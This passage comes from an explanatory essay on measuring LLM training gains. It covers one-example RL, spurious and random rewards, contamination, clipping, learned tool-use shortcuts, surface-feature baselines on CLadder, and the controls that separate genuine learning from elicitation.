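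Tu and colleagues also compared published results with their own standardised runs. On AIME 2024, the scores differed by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 for Polaris-7B. They take these differences as a sign of how sensitive results are to test conditions, and don't claim that either model failed to improve. Some developers average over 32 or 64 attempts at each question, which removes most of the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in which 30 questions the test contains or in how one training run turned out.

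The number of attempts can create a gain by itself. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 83%. Tu and colleagues found that in published reports, the trained model often gets many more attempts than the original model. With those extra attempts, the original model would also appear to improve, even without training.

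### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning on very few examples makes these controls especially important, because the reported gains are enormous. In the version that researchers use for mathematics, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one, usually giving it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

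advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on a single problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same result.

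One of the training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The model could nearly solve it before training. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is more precise than the 12.8 in the answer key. During training, its accuracy on this problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its accuracy on other problems kept improving long after that. Eventually its reasoning about the sail became gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

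The phrase "one example" understates how much data went into this result. To rank the candidate problems, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 of them. They also used test scores to choose which stage of training to report, which is hidden tuning in the sense of Perez and colleagues. By that stage, the model had written nearly two million answers to the sail problem. The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points, and the other two were problems for which the model almost never produced the answer given in the key.

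The most revealing results come from changing the answer key or removing the reward:

| Training on the sail problem | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the answer in the key | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more precise answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| No reward, with the rest of the method unchanged, including a term that encourages varied output | 65.4% |

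The full method raised accuracy by 38.8 points and the version without a reward raised it by 29.4, so the reward for the right answer added 9.4 points. About three quarters of the gain didn't require any information about the right answer. Similarly, demonstrations with random labels can keep part of their benefit.

The answer format is one likely source of the rest. Before training, the model responded to one of the test problems by repeating the word "Highlight" and gave no final answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the format may explain most of the gain from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full set, although the sail problem brought a clear improvement beyond format correction. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the way a scoring program extracts the answer can also shift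 scores on mathematics problems by up to 10 points.

Training on one mathematics problem also improved results in other subjects. Training on one geometry problem raised the same model's accuracy on easy school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A mathematics problem can't teach a model much chemistry, so the training probably changed something general, such as how the model lays out its reasoning or whether it finishes its answers.

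Other models gained much less. The sail problem raised the MATH-500 score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8%, while the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. One example again did at least as well as the full set, but the full set's gain was small.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the training problems and replaced the reward with increasingly uninformative ones. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math and measured the gain on MATH-500:

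| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards gave Qwen 74% of the gain from correct ones. The spurious rewards that helped Qwen often failed to help other model families. OLMo2-7B, for example, gained only from correct rewards.

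To see why the result for random rewards is so odd, it helps to measure how much information a faulty reward contains. Gupta and Joshi use

*J* = 1 − share of wrong answers that get a reward − share of correct answers that don't

A perfect reward has *J* = 1. A coin flip rewards half of the wrong answers and withholds the reward from half of the correct ones, so *J* = 0 and the model should learn nothing from it. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were wrong, close to the 75.9% it reached when none were wrong. When half of the rewards were wrong, it didn't learn. The mathematics model's gain under random rewards must therefore come from something other than information in the rewards.

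The reward for incorrect answers is less clear-cut because it may have contained some information. In another study in the survey, researchers built labels that were meant to be wrong from a model's mistakes, but found that 16.4% of them were correct because of gaps in the answer key or the comparison program.

Changing the prompt can have almost as large an effect as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, describes an irrelevant ("spurious") prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training. This gain is hard to explain except by elicitation or a better format. The prompt and training gains may have been measured from different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't show that training contributed only 2 of the 21.4 points. But the result supports Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's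 argument that a claim of improved reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model with a good few-shot prompt, which needs no training.

### Memory, clipping or confidence

When rewards are random, an answer's advantage doesn't depend on its content and averages zero. Researchers disagree about how this noise leads to higher scores.

Wu and colleagues proposed contamination as an explanation, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they used random rewards and inverted rewards, which go only to wrong answers. They found substantial contamination of MATH-500 in the Qwen mathematics models and suggested that random rewards mostly strengthen memorised solutions. One way to detect such memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a test problem and see whether it can complete the text.

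*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the network from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But its method assumes part of this conclusion, because it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that only learned to finish its answers would also get such questions right.

Shao and colleagues offer a different explanation. The training method limits, or "clips", how much the probability of each word can increase in one update:

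new probability ≤ (1 + ε) × old probability

If ε is 0.2, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. According to the later version of *Spurious Rewards*, this limit favours behaviour that was already common in the model, even when the rewards are random. If that behaviour usually leads to correct answers, accuracy rises. The gain would then come from eliciting existing behaviour, which might include recalling memorised answers.

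In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues disputed both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived limits on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. Clipping does reduce the model's entropy, making it more confident and its answers less varied, but they found that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better performance. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and they take this as evidence that contamination of the Qwen mathematics models can't be the whole explanation.

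That evidence is limited because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, and Chen and colleagues tested mainly on MATH-500, the benchmark in dispute. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. So it's still unclear whether random rewards help reliably, how much of the gain comes from memory, and whether the same mechanism operates in different model families.

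Testing on new problems would settle at least part of this. The gain from random rewards should disappear on problems written after the model's release if the rewards bring out memorised answers, but remain if they improve the format or bring out a real ability. Wang and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, show that training with correct rewards can help on new problems. With 1,209 training problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. That is only about two more correct answers out of 30, and the result does not test random rewards.

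### A real gain with a shortcut inside it

Training can improve a model's answers and teach it a shortcut at the same time. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could search the web and run Python code. The training data contained 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. In some runs, they added an irrelevant tag to every factual question, such as one resembling a web index number. They tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the tag.

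These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model didn't train on. The search columns show how often the model searched the web.

| | Searches, with tag | Searches, without tag | Accuracy, with tag | Accuracy, without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Trained without the tag | 1.5% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Trained with the tag | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
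| Trained with the tag and a penalty for unnecessary tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 88.8% |

The tag increased searches by 39.2 points in the model trained with it and by 1.4 points in the control, so the training accounts for nearly all of the effect. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this effect, because the trained model was almost as accurate with the tag as without it. A different cue, an instruction to put the answer between two markers, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% in the model trained with it.

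The training also taught the model something useful. In a run without tags, accuracy on the factual questions rose from 25.4% to 55.2%. This gain matters even though the model also learned a shortcut, but it is not evidence that the model had learned when searching is necessary.

When the researchers instead put code-like tags on the mathematics problems, the model hardly ever ran unnecessary code on factual questions. Its accuracy on the mathematics task had barely improved in training, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only once a model has learned to use the tool well. But that can't be enough, because the model had learned the factual task, and code-like tags on those questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The meaning of the tag evidently matters too, and it's hard to separate these influences with only two tools.

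The penalty worked well, but it relied on another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary. Like an instruction that names the intended feature, it gave the training process information that the examples didn't contain.

### New items with old patterns

New test items can still contain patterns that a model has already learned. The program CLadder can generate unlimited new yes/no questions about cause and effect, which a model can't have memorised. Each question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely.

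Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and tested four open models. Before fine-tuning, the models' accuracy was between 52.1% and 63.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, every model scored above 80%, and after 16,000, above 94%. By the usual standards, this looks like a large gain on new questions.

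The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many small decision trees. Using only surface features, such as question length, the first two probabilities, and whether words like "increase" appeared, it scored 87%. For one type of question, the correct answer depended only on whether the question contained "not". For another, comparing the first two numbers was usually enough. This kind of baseline is useful for evaluating any few-shot gain on generated items, because it shows how high a score is possible without doing the task.

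A test from a different source should reveal whether the gain depends on CLadder's patterns. The researchers used CounterBench, a separate set of questions about what would have happened under other circumstances:

| | Before fine-tuning | After 4,000 CLadder examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 50.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.5% | 59.2% |
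| Random forest on surface features | | 79.1% |

The fine-tuning gains partly transferred, but the random forest transferred better than any of the fine-tuned models. The two sets must therefore share surface patterns, so we can't tell from the transfer whether the models learned some causal reasoning or only those patterns.

Clarke and colleagues argue that commercial models also rely on such patterns. Five of these models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy when the description of which variables influence which was removed. But a competent reader could guess many of the answers without that description, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, including some that scored above 90% on CLadder. That fits the argument, but scores so close to chance from such strong models might also come from the required one-word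 answers or a problem in the test.

### What a genuine gain should require

A gain should count as learning the intended task only if accuracy rises on conflict cases, because a shortcut alone can raise the overall score. In the invented test, the shortcut learner beat the task learner by 87.5% to 80%. Few-shot fine-tuning has also raised ordinary scores while lowering scores on HANS. If a model already gets nearly all conflict cases right, it is enough that its accuracy on them doesn't fall.

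The test items should be new, and at least some should come from a different source. A simple classifier that sees only surface features should do badly on them, since otherwise those features could explain a successful transfer.

The gain should also hold over several samples of training examples. Suppose the company with the letters draws five sets of 16 examples and gets gains of 15, 12, 3, 14 and −4 points. The average is 8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18. If the company had drawn only the first set, it would have reported a gain of 15 points.

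Finally, the gain should be larger than the gain from a control that omits the information the model is supposed to learn. The company could fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same letters with random labels. These invented averages over many samples show why it needs both the control and the conflict cases:

| New letters | Before training | After random labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
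| Agreement cases (90%) | 60% | 64% | 76% |
| Conflict cases (10%) | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| Overall | 60% | 64% | 75% |

Four of the 15 points don't depend on correct labels, so they probably come from a better format or from elicitation. Correct labels add another 12 points on agreement cases but only 2 on conflict cases, so the model has learned a little about sorting letters and much more about a cue.

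The choice of control can change the measured gain considerably. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the right answer scored 9.4 points higher than training without a reward, but 17.8 points higher than rewarding the wrong answer 4. The larger difference includes the damage done by rewarding the wrong answer. A control that misleads the model therefore makes the real training look better than it is, so it's safer to use several controls and report the smallest difference.

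The difference between a method and its control can also arise by chance. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than training with random ones. With 500 test problems, the standard error of that difference is at most about 3.2 points, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty.

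### Should elicitation count?

If training on one problem makes a model solve twice as many new problems, the model is more useful to someone who only needs correct answers, whether or not the ability was new. Better formatting also makes it more useful if the user's software needs that format. For these users, subtracting the control's gain would understate how useful the training was.

But a gain from elicitation isn't evidence that the model learned the task from its examples. The difference matters for tasks that pretraining didn't cover, such as sorting letters by a company's internal rules, where a method that gained 30 points on mathematics problems might gain nothing. It also matters for cost, because the labels weren't worth collecting if an instruction, a better prompt or a reward-free version of the training achieves the same improvement.

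It therefore makes sense to count both kinds of gain but report them separately. The total improvement on new items measures how useful the training was, and the advantage over an uninformative control is the better estimate of what the learner learned from the examples.

Giving the original model repeated attempts can help show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a trained model solves a problem 80% of the time and the original model solves it 20% of the time. With 16 attempts, the original has a 97% chance of solving it at least once, so the training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which the advantage of reinforcement learning narrowed or disappeared when the original model got the same number of attempts. They also cite work in which long training produced solutions that repeated sampling from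 the original model didn't, which is better evidence of a new ability.

This comparison doesn't work for yes/no questions, because almost any model that varies its answers will soon give both. Even with numerical answers, a model given enough attempts will guess correctly. The researcher then has to check the reasoning too, or use a rule that the model can't have seen before, like the hidden thresholds on lists of numbers in Wei and colleagues' experiment.
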